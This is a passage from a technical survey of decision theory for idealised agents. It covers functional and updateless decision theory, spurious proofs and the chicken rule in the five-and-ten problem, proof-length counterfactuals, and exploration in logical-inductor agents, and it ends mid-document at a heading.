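To pose this question, Omega has to edit the agent. It could find the part of the program that computes the digit's parity and replace the result. This is easy if that part is a single labelled subroutine, but much harder if the knowledge is spread through a mind or obscure code. It is harder still to say what Omega should edit to find out what the agent would do if the number 1 were even.

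Critics concluded that the question has no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. Omega can objectively determine what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even, by running the program on that input. But an agent that can do the arithmetic can detect this query. Omega therefore has to choose between a well-defined question that the agent can detect and one that it can't detect but that may not be well defined.

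In this game, a UDT agent that knows the digit is even will pay only if its prior still gives weight to the branch in which the digit is odd. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The agent therefore needs a prior from before it did the calculation, and has to keep using that prior afterwards.

One argument for accepting this imagines an AI that cannot compute the digit but has to write a program that can, and that will play the game. The AI is choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. It should take the bet, so it should write a program that pays even when the parity of the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a report of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, describes the same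 tension between a "stupid" agent, which can't compute the digit and should agree to pay, and a "smart" one, which can compute it.

It is less clear how much mathematics the prior should leave out. It must exclude the digit but include enough for the agent to understand the offer and work out what Omega will do. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements they haven't yet proved, are one source of such priors, but someone would still have to decide when to stop updating them.

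### Functional decision theory and impossible observations

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed a related theory for an academic audience. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but someone who imagines one giving a different answer should imagine the other doing so too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states the general principle that all instances of the function change together in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines.

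CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, whereas FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends on that same function, so under FDT it changes along with the act. FDT therefore gives each option the same value as EDT does, and recommends one-boxing. But in the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision function, so FDT recommends smoking, while the usual form of EDT recommends against it.

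FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. A CDT agent that sees x takes x as a fact about the world when it evaluates its acts. An FDT agent uses x to identify its choice as the function's output on input x, and it doesn't hold x fixed when it imagines other outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses among whole policies, which brings FDT close to UDT.

As a result, FDT can recommend an act that would make the agent's own observation impossible. Suppose a blackmailer predicts people perfectly and threatens only those who would pay. An agent receives a threat and considers refusing. If its decision function outputs "refuse" on this input, the blackmailer would have foreseen this and made no threat. Under FDT, that is a reason to refuse. For the same reason, FDT recommends one-boxing in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even when the agent sees that the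 box is full.

Soares has defended this reasoning by saying that "*all* decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions". If a program always picks its highest-ranked action, then its picking any other action would be a contradiction. FDT applies the same idea to the situations the agent could find itself in.

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and published his criticisms in 2018 as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He describes someone who has done something that would ruin them if it became known, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened,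 but this person already has been, so avoiding the threat is not an option.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* turned this into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields the most. FDT violates this principle in the essay's example, where one of two open boxes contains a live bomb. FDT can recommend taking that box because an agent disposed to take it would almost certainly have found no bomb there.

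Defenders replied in the comments on Schwarz's post. One argued in 2019 that if the predictor is perfect, the cases in which FDT does badly can't occur, and that if it is only reliable, they are rare enough for FDT to come out ahead on average. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought it was a better test to compare how agents do once they face a given problem, however it came about. He admitted that he couldn't prove this test was better. A commenter on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* said that choosing a measure of success is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory. This seems right, since each side's measure favours its own theory.

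Another defender pointed out in 2022 that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $100,000 and the demand is $1. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is more than 100,000 times as likely to threaten someone who would pay as someone who would refuse. If the demand is $99,000, the blackmailer has to be only about 1 per cent more likely to threaten someone who would pay. Few real blackmailers could meet the condition for the $1 demand, so Schwarz's example is more extreme than it looks. But his objection needs only one possible case in which FDT recommends that a real victim lose $100,000 to save $1.

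A third defence says that the person who receives the threat may not be real, and that someone who refuses is very probably a counterfactual version of themselves who exists only in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His answer is strongest when the blackmailer predicts people without running copies of them, because then there is no simulated victim to be unsure. If the blackmailer does run copies, a victim can reasonably wonder whether they are one, but then CDT can recommend refusing for the reasons given in the previous section, so FDT isn't needed.

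Schwarz also argued that an agent can get the benefits of refusing to pay without changing decision theory. A CDT agent that is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. The 2022 commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them.

Schwarz's more technical objection is that FDT requires an agent to suppose mathematical falsehoods, from which anything follows. If the function outputs "one-box", an agent that supposes it outputs "two-box" could infer both that the opaque box would be empty and that it would contain $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be false, but they concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the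 kind of agent that two-boxes, which contradicts no theorem. A later proposal takes a similar approach by letting an agent's source code vary with its policy.

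## Agents that can prove what they will do, 2010 to 2016

Contributors to LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found agents that go wrong because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, years before Schwarz raised this as an objection. These agents choose by proving theorems. Each has access to its own source code and the code of its world, and it looks for proofs of statements like "if I do *a*, I get 10". The agent is asking itself what would happen if it did *a*, and it can tell that this is a counterfactual if it finds a proof that it will not do *a*.

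### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent A and its universe U as two short programs, each with access to the other's code:

```
A():
    search for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
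    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent takes the $5 only if it can prove that this pays more than taking the $10. If its search for a proof runs for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though U pays more for taking the $10.

The explanation depends on how logicians use "if" and on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Logicians count "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Löb's theorem applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also prove facts about programs. According to the theorem, if PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA can prove P. This is surprising because most people who use PA believe that whatever it proves is true, yet PA can prove this about a particular statement only if it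 can prove the statement itself.

Now let P be the statement "if A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it. Since P rates the $5 above the $10, the agent takes the $5.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent has not taken the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
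4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, so PA can reproduce it.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, because the agent does take the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true in the logician's sense. The agent therefore can't correct itself by thinking longer. A little uncertainty doesn't help much either, since an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can reason the same way about the case where it does.

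People also make odd predictions about things they know they won't do. Someone about to take the $10 might think they would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks like the worse choice. But the program's absurd prediction is about the better option, which it never takes, so it never gets evidence against the prediction.

### Why the order of the search matters

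Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the mirror image of P, "if A takes 10, U pays 10, and if A takes 5, U pays 0", because a proof of that statement wouldn't make it true. The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of the right kind, and takes the $10 only by default. An agent that proved the mirror image might also find a proof that favours the $5, so proving the mirror image wouldn't guarantee that it takes the $10.

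Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent with no default. It searches for any proof of what the two actions pay, then takes the action with the higher proven payoff, so its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs are easy to prove from U's code. But someone could rewrite U so that it behaves identically and is much harder to follow. The proof of the true payoffs would then get longer, while the spurious proof need not grow much, since it doesn't involve calculating what U would pay for taking the $10.

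Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, explains that the spurious argument works only if the agent knows something about the order in which it searches for proofs. The argument twice moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof". For these steps, the agent must know, for example, that it would find any proof of "the $10 pays 0" before a proof that the $10 pays something else. If the argument worked without such knowledge, the agent could also use it to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

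### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, also proposed a remedy for spurious proofs. Slepnev (2011) published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, with a proof that it works. Before doing anything else, the agent checks for each action *a* whether PA proves that it will not take *a*. If it finds such a proof, it takes *a* immediately. When there are only two actions, an agent that proves it will take one takes the other. People call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

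If the agent finds no such proof, then for each action *a* it looks for a payoff *u* such that PA proves "if A takes *a*, U returns *u*", and it takes the action with the highest payoff. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. The agent can use it to check whether a statement has a proof without limiting the length of the search. An earlier version used a fixed limit, which Slepnev disliked as a "magic constant" that nothing in the problem determines.

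In the five-and-ten problem, suppose PA proved that the agent will not take the $10. The rule would make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound (proves only truths), there is no such proof. There is also no proof that the $10 pays 0, because PA can prove from U's code alone that the $10 pays 10, and the two statements together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent is left with proofs that the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 10, so it takes the $10.

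The agent never needs to carry out the threat in the rule. The threat alone prevents PA from proving that any option is impossible, so the agent can ask "what if I did *a*?" about each one without knowing that the premise is false. Slepnev writes that the oracle ensures that "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". Someone who assumes that PA is sound can still prove from outside PA that the agent takes the $10.

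Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The universe program calls A once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. PA can prove from this program that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Because it relies on these proofs, the agent doesn't need to work out whether it is the predictor's copy or be told where its copies are. This holds even if someone has scrambled the universe's code, as long as PA can prove that the scrambled version is equivalent to the original.

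Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes exploration as the corresponding remedy for those agents.

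Another objection is that the rule covers only proofs about the agent's choice. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Suppose brain scans let us prove that the agent will picture a 5, without first proving anything about what it will choose. We can also prove that if it chose the $10, it would have pictured a 10. If the agent then supposes that it chooses the $10, it reaches a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. A predictor's forecast could take the place of the mental picture.

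This objection fails if the agent's proof system is deductively closed, which means that it includes everything that follows from what it has proved. An agent with a halting oracle has such a system. The two facts about the picture imply that the agent won't choose the $10, so the chicken rule would apply. The objection has some force against an agent that checks proofs only up to a certain length, because the proof of the false payoff might fall just inside the limit and the proof about the choice just outside it. Letting the chicken rule search slightly longer proofs than the rest of the program would probably solve this. The essay's broader complaint is harder to answer, because the rule prevents one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what a correct counterfactual would be.

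### Agents that do not need the rule

Benson-Tilsen shows that an agent can get the same protection from the order in which it searches. His agent also has a halting oracle. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove would follow. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

Suppose the first payoff the agent tries to prove is 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If there were a proof that the agent takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" would also be provable, because its premise would be provably false. The agent would then store 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, and would take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the agent does take the $5.

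Suppose the agent begins, for every action, with an imaginary payoff higher than any real one. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would also prove that this action yields the imaginary payoff. The agent would then take an action with that payoff stored, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it contains no such proof, and the agent stores only true payoffs. This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent of this kind is guaranteed the best available result, whatever the universe pays, if and only if it starts with the best possible payoff or a higher one.

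*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the same idea in a simple algorithm. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. Spurious proofs are therefore either absent or harmless.

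*A simple approach to 5-and-10* uses a similar method. Its agent collects every table of payoffs that it can prove correct, gives each action the highest payoff any table assigns it, and picks the best. A spurious table can make an action look better than it is but never worse. It could mislead the agent only by making a poor action look at least as good as the best one, and the agent would then take that action and find that the table was wrong.

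Slepnev noted in a comment on Garrabrant's 2017 essay that agents with a halting oracle, or agents defined in modal logic, do not need the chicken rule. This modal logic has a symbol for "it is provable that", which lets researchers calculate what agents defined in it do without running any search.

The protection works only when an agent is reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply their algorithm to a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA can prove that this program never outputs Medium, so it can prove that Medium would yield 3. If the algorithm considers Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The program will never do what the algorithm recommends, so nothing makes the spurious proof's conclusion false. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count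 as an agent, and what it could mean to ask what would happen if "always Low" chose High.

### Are short proofs more trustworthy?

These methods keep spurious proofs from affecting a particular agent's choice, but they don't identify which "if" statements are spurious. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed counting "if P then Q" as spurious when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q. Someone replied that the formal system could be rigged to make some proofs longer than others, so that this test would give the wrong answer.

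Garrabrant later proposed a related conjecture at a MIRI workshop: Q is a genuine counterfactual consequence of P whenever the shortest proof of "if P then Q" is much shorter than any proof of "if P then not Q". In Newcomb's problem, for example, "the box is empty" is a genuine consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "genuine" undefined. Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture must be false, but after failing to find a good counterexample they began to call it the "trolljecture".

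Sam Eisenstat then found one, which he presents in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. It uses this universe and agent:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10 and the agent ought to take it. But PA proves that action 1 pays 0. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that if a system like PA proves its own consistency, it is in fact inconsistent. It goes like this:

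1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, since otherwise U would have paid 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its proof search succeeds. PA therefore proves that action 1 pays 10. PA can also verify that the search succeeds, so it proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. PA is consistent and proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, so it can't also prove that action 1 pays 0. In other words, the supposition in step 1 doesn't contradict PA.
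4. If we add that supposition to PA as a new axiom, the enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is inconsistent. The supposition does contradict PA after all, which means that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

The agent can't also find a proof that action 1 yields 10. If it did, it would take action 1, and PA would have proved that the agent gets both 0 and 10. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

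PA has no proof of the opposite statement, that action 1 would yield something other than 0. Such a proof would have to rule out that PA is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since PA proves only that action 1 would yield 0, the conjecture implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would really have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

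One possible defence is that PA can't prove its own consistency, so someone reasoning within PA has no grounds to expect 10. Eisenstat allows that we might reasonably be unsure whether the payoff would be 10 or 0, but the conjecture makes 0 certain, which is hard to accept. He calls the proof "causally backwards" because it goes from the agent's action back to the success of the search that would have caused it, an inference that causal surgery rules out. The agent in the cosmic-ray example makes the same mistake.

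Eisenstat answers the objection that "no proof" is not the same as "a long proof" with a version in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by tracing the agent's computation, which ends in action 2. But this proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n, so for large n it is far shorter.

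Benja Fallenstein gave another counterexample, in which the payoff depends directly on whether the telltale exists. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10. An agent that searches from the best outcome down takes action 2 and gets only 5, even though PA has no proof that it won't take action 1. To take action 1, the agent would need a proof that doing so pays 10. By Gödel's theorem, PA could have such a proof only if it also proved that the agent won't take action 1. The agent can therefore prove that taking action 1 would pay 0.

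*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a revised conjecture from a later workshop, and its update reports another counterexample by Eisenstat. The same backwards reasoning appears in a later puzzle, Troll Bridge.

### Reasoning about an altered copy

Another approach is for the agent to ask what would happen if a different program were in its place, rather than what would follow if its own code returned something it doesn't return. Benson-Tilsen points out that this gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. To evaluate the $10, the agent puts the program "return 10" into the universe and calculates that it gets 10. This program doesn't search for proofs, so there is no loop to which Löb's theorem could apply. The premise is also true, because "return 10" does return 10.

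In a more detailed proposal from an online forum, the agent considers a copy of itself that is identical except that it takes a fixed action in the present situation. The proposal's analogy is a professor who wonders what would happen if he slashed his own car's tyres. If he assumes that he chose this in his usual sensible way, he might infer that he had an excellent reason. But he wants to know what would happen to someone just like him who simply did it.

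This removes the agent's reason for drawing strange conclusions from its own act, but it can give other agents a new telltale. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperate-or-defect game described earlier. Its opponent can read its code, and cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. The agent evaluates one altered copy that always cooperates and another that always defects. Neither copy's action depends on what the opponent does, so the opponent defects against both. The agent calculates that it would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it defects. If the opponent would have cooperated with the unaltered agent, the agent has lost the chance to get 2 from mutual cooperation. In this report's terms, the query is unfaithful because the opponent can tell the copies from the original, even though the copies do exactly what the premise requires.

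The proposal accepts this and adds an assumption that agents should not distinguish between a player that committed to an action in advance and one that decides on the spot. It argues that if an agent refuses to cooperate with committed cooperators, nobody has a reason to commit to cooperating with it. This is a sensible argument about how to design the opponent, but it doesn't help an agent whose opponent works differently, and the proposal concedes that the assumption seems quite restrictive.

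The method also requires the agent to know which parts of the world to replace. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes if it replaces both of the universe's calls to its program. If it replaces only the call that makes the choice, the contents of the box stay fixed and it two-boxes, as CDT recommends. One commenter therefore objected that the proposal is basically CDT and might fail on the problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve. A commenter on Slepnev's post had already noted that anyone who can find every instance of the agent in the world has already solved the problem. Benson-Tilsen set the method aside for a similar reason. He wanted to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by logical deduction.

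## Exploration that the agent can see coming, 2016 to 2018

A proof-based agent can compare actions only if it can prove the utility of each one, which most agents can't do. From 2016, researchers at MIRI studied agents that instead assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what their own code will do. These agents also have trouble working out what would happen if they did *a* once they are confident that they won't do *a*. The main remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action. But exploration helps only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore.

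### Probabilities as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day a slow process announces new theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. A logical inductor is any sequence of daily prices that no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit by making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

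If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as *n* grows, because a trader could profit from any other lasting price. A logical inductor also learns its own current prices. This could create a paradox for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, because buyers would profit at any lower price and sellers at any higher one. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so the traders stop wanting to trade somewhere very close to 50 cents.

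An agent can use these prices, written Pₙ for day *n*, to choose its action Aₙ. As EDT recommends, it takes the action with the highest expected value of its utility Uₙ, conditional on taking that action. But the inductor learns what the agent usually does, so the price of an action it never takes approaches zero. Close to zero, the conditional expected utility can be almost anything, and at zero, computing it requires dividing by zero, a familiar problem for EDT.

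Garrabrant showed in April 2017 how badly this can turn out in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent takes either a $5 bill, worth 0.5 utility, or a $10 bill, worth 1. Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth and trades in conditional contracts, which are void unless the agent takes a particular action. The trader uses them to hold the expected utility of the $5 near 0.5 and that of the $10 near 0, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's contracts about the $5 were accurate and its contracts about the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The agent keeps taking the $5 for ever, as the proof-based agent did after finding a spurious proof.

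Eisenstat noted in a comment that this case is easy to repair. The true payoffs have short proofs, so it is enough to give proven statements a probability of 1 and keep the prices consistent. The example matters because it represents harder problems, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs of its actions and has to generalise from experience.

### Taking every action sometimes

The usual remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with a probability of at least ε, a small positive number. Garrabrant's version of the agent is:

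```
A_n:
    if P_n(A_n = 5)  < ε:  take 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:  take 10
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):  take 5
    otherwise:  take 10
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule with probabilities in place of proofs. Suppose the agent prefers the $10. If the price of "the agent takes the $5" were below ε, the agent would take the $5 and buyers would profit. If the price stayed above ε, the agent would never take the $5 and sellers would profit. The price therefore settles near ε, and the agent takes the $5 on about that fraction of days. No efficient trader can predict which days, even though the agent's program is deterministic.

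Keeping the agent away from the $10 now costs the rich trader money, because the trader's contracts about taking the $10 come into force whenever the agent explores by taking it. The trader eventually runs out of money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

Unlike an agent with the original chicken rule, this one has to carry out its threat. A commenter asked whether the agent could avoid ever taking the unwanted action if other traders were funded to keep every action's price above ε. Eisenstat replied that the malicious trader's contracts would still be void, so that trader would lose money only if the agent sometimes took the action.

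Exploring involves deliberately taking bad actions, so it would be better to do it less and less over time. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, works out how quickly the rate can fall. If the agent explores on day *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, it can expect to explore only once, and a rich enough trader can survive that. A rate of 1/*n* also falls to zero, but the expected number of explorations is infinite. But a trader could bet only on days that are powers of 2, where the rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum. The solution is to give every efficiently computable set of days a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of exploring on the *k*th day of each set is then made at least the set's weight divided by *k*. The overall rate still falls to zero, but the agent explores infinitely often on every set of days that a trader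 could pick out.

No such schedule is safe if one of the actions would destroy everything, because the agent should not take that action even once. A 2018 proposal, covered in the next section, makes the probability of exploring infinitesimal.

### An unexpected action and a habit

Exploration only shows an agent what it would get by taking an action unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Stealing once as a random exploration might bring a high reward, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. If the agent concluded from this that it should steal regularly, it would not get the job.

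Garrabrant's first obstacle is a numerical version of this problem. The agent again chooses between 5 and 10, but its utility is now

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking the 10, and much more if the market expects it to take the 5. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. With ε = 0.01, the payoffs are:

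| What the agent usually does | Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) | Utility if it takes 5 | Utility if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| take 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets an extra 0.005 on the rare days when it explores the 10, because the market didn't predict that it would explore. The agent learns that the 10 is better and switches. Once the market predicts the switch, the agent's usual payoff falls from 0.104 to 0.011. When it now explores the 5 it gets only 0.006, so its experience never gives it a reason to switch back.

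The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict its occasional random defections, so they bring a high reward. The agent learns from this to defect, which the opponent then learns to predict.

In a related puzzle, Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the predictor's forecast. Nisan Stiennon gives a version for logical inductors in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* (2018). The predictor uses the previous day's prices, and the agent's utility is $1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(the agent one-boxes), plus $1,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that reliably one-boxes gets about $1,000,000. But when it explores by taking both, the predictor still forecasts one-boxing, and the agent gets about $1,001,000.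 It therefore learns to take both boxes, the predictor's forecast changes to match, and the agent's payoff drops to little more than $1,000.

EDT usually recommends one-boxing, but this EDT agent takes both boxes because it knows too much about itself. Let p be the probability that its inductor currently assigns to one-boxing, and suppose that the predictor uses the same inductor. The agent's utility is 10p, minus 1 if it one-boxes. An inductor learns its own current probabilities, so the agent knows p while it is deciding. It expects 10p − 1 from one-boxing and 10p from two-boxing, so it prefers two-boxing whatever p is. Its knowledge of its own policy "screens off" the predictor, because it already knows everything the forecast depends on and its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast. It ends up with about 10ε, while a reliable one-boxer would get 9.

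If the predictor knows the actual choice and not just its probability, one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing yields 0, so the agent one-boxes. A causal version of the agent, which judges each action only by the days on which it explored that action, makes the same choices as the original agent in both cases. What these agents choose depends on whether the predictor knows more about the choice than they do, and the difference between EDT and CDT largely disappears.

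A perfect predictor causes further trouble in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where it fills the large box only if the agent would one-box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent has an exploration rule that makes it do the opposite whenever it is too sure of what it will do. If it saw a full box infinitely often, it would one-box every time, because the predictor is never wrong, and it would become almost certain that it one-boxes on seeing a full box. The rule would then make it take both boxes, which is a contradiction, so the agent can see a full box only finitely many times. After that, whenever the predictor works out what the agent would do with a full box, the rule triggers and the agent would take both. The large box therefore stays empty for ever because of exploration that happens only in the predictor's query.

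### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. The predictor is now much more powerful than the agent, but the agent knows a random bit b, either 0 or 1, that the predictor doesn't. The agent's utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × b × Q) / 1000,

where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 if b is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1. This pays 0.005 in the first case and 0.110 in the second, an average of 0.0575. But the agent learns to take the 10 in both cases and averages only about 0.01. When b is 1, its present action has no effect on what it would have done if b were 0. When b is 0, the forecast doesn't affect its payoff.

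This is similar to counterfactual mugging, and Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. Someone who has no secret may still accept a small social disadvantage to behave as if they had one, because this makes it easier to keep a secret when they do. Poker players face the same problem. Before learning b, an agent would want to commit to the better policy, so it would prefer to replace its own decision procedure.

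A UDT agent would use its prior for b to choose the better policy. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor, whose earlier beliefs don't work like a Bayesian prior that the agent can go back to.

### An agent that observes whether it is exploring

In Newcomb-like problems, it would help if the predictor could predict exploration. One way to allow this is to have an early stage of the inductor decide whether the agent explores. By the time the agent acts, however, a later stage of the same inductor has also learned the decision. If the decision is not to explore, that stage again assigns some actions a probability of practically zero.

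Stiennon built a small model of this situation in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018). It is the clearest formal description of a detecting agent from this period. It has seven variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the action, from a finite set |
| E | whether the agent explores and, if so, which action it has to take |
| O | what the agent observes before it decides |
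| U | the utility it receives |
| P | its prior, a joint probability distribution over A, E, O and U |
| R | random bits that the agent can use |
| C | its output, which gives a probability distribution over U for each action |

The agent is a function from P, O and R to C. For each action, C gives the agent's prediction of what it would get by taking that action. Usually E lets the agent choose, and A is the action with the highest expected utility according to C. With a small positive probability, E forces a particular action instead. The decision problem specifies how O depends on E and how likely each utility is.

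The prior P has to be accurate, meaning that if an agent with this prior runs in this environment, the resulting distribution over A, E, O and U is also P. This definition is circular, because P describes the agent's behaviour, which depends on P, so Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to find a P that fits.

An agent does well if, for every such P, its expected utility is high and C is accurate for the action that the agent actually takes. C is accurate if the distribution it gives for that action is close to the true distribution of U given the action. Distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The criterion doesn't directly test the distributions that C gives for other actions, though bad ones can lead the agent to a poor choice.

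The difficult case is when O reveals E with certainty. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind a left or a right door, and O tells the agent where the prize is and whether the agent is exploring. An agent that ignores O can calculate the expected utility of opening each door from P, because exploration gives both actions a positive probability. But the expected utility is one half for each, so the agent does no better than guessing. Now suppose the agent updates on O and learns that the prize is on the left and that it isn't exploring. If it always opens the left door in this situation, opening the right door has probability zero, and the agent can't calculate the expected utility of doing so.

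O is a telltale, but it does a different kind of harm from the telltales in a lender's test or a predictor's simulation. The agent can't misbehave while exploring, because E forces its action. The harm comes on ordinary days, when the agent knows it isn't exploring and so can't use what it learned from exploring. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a failure to generalise, because an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat exploration as a separate case.

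In the comments on Stiennon's model, one participant called exploration a "hack" and thought that a good decision theory should need only an agent's natural uncertainty about what it will do before it has finished thinking. Another asked why, then, almost all algorithms for choosing repeatedly between slot machines rely on exploration. The first replied that those algorithms explore to gain information for later rounds, which is different from exploring in a single decision just to make a counterfactual well defined. The distinction is reasonable, but exploration serves both purposes for Garrabrant's agent, which faces a long series of decisions. Its exploration defines the conditional expectations and also makes traders lose money on false ones.

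### Scoring only the action taken

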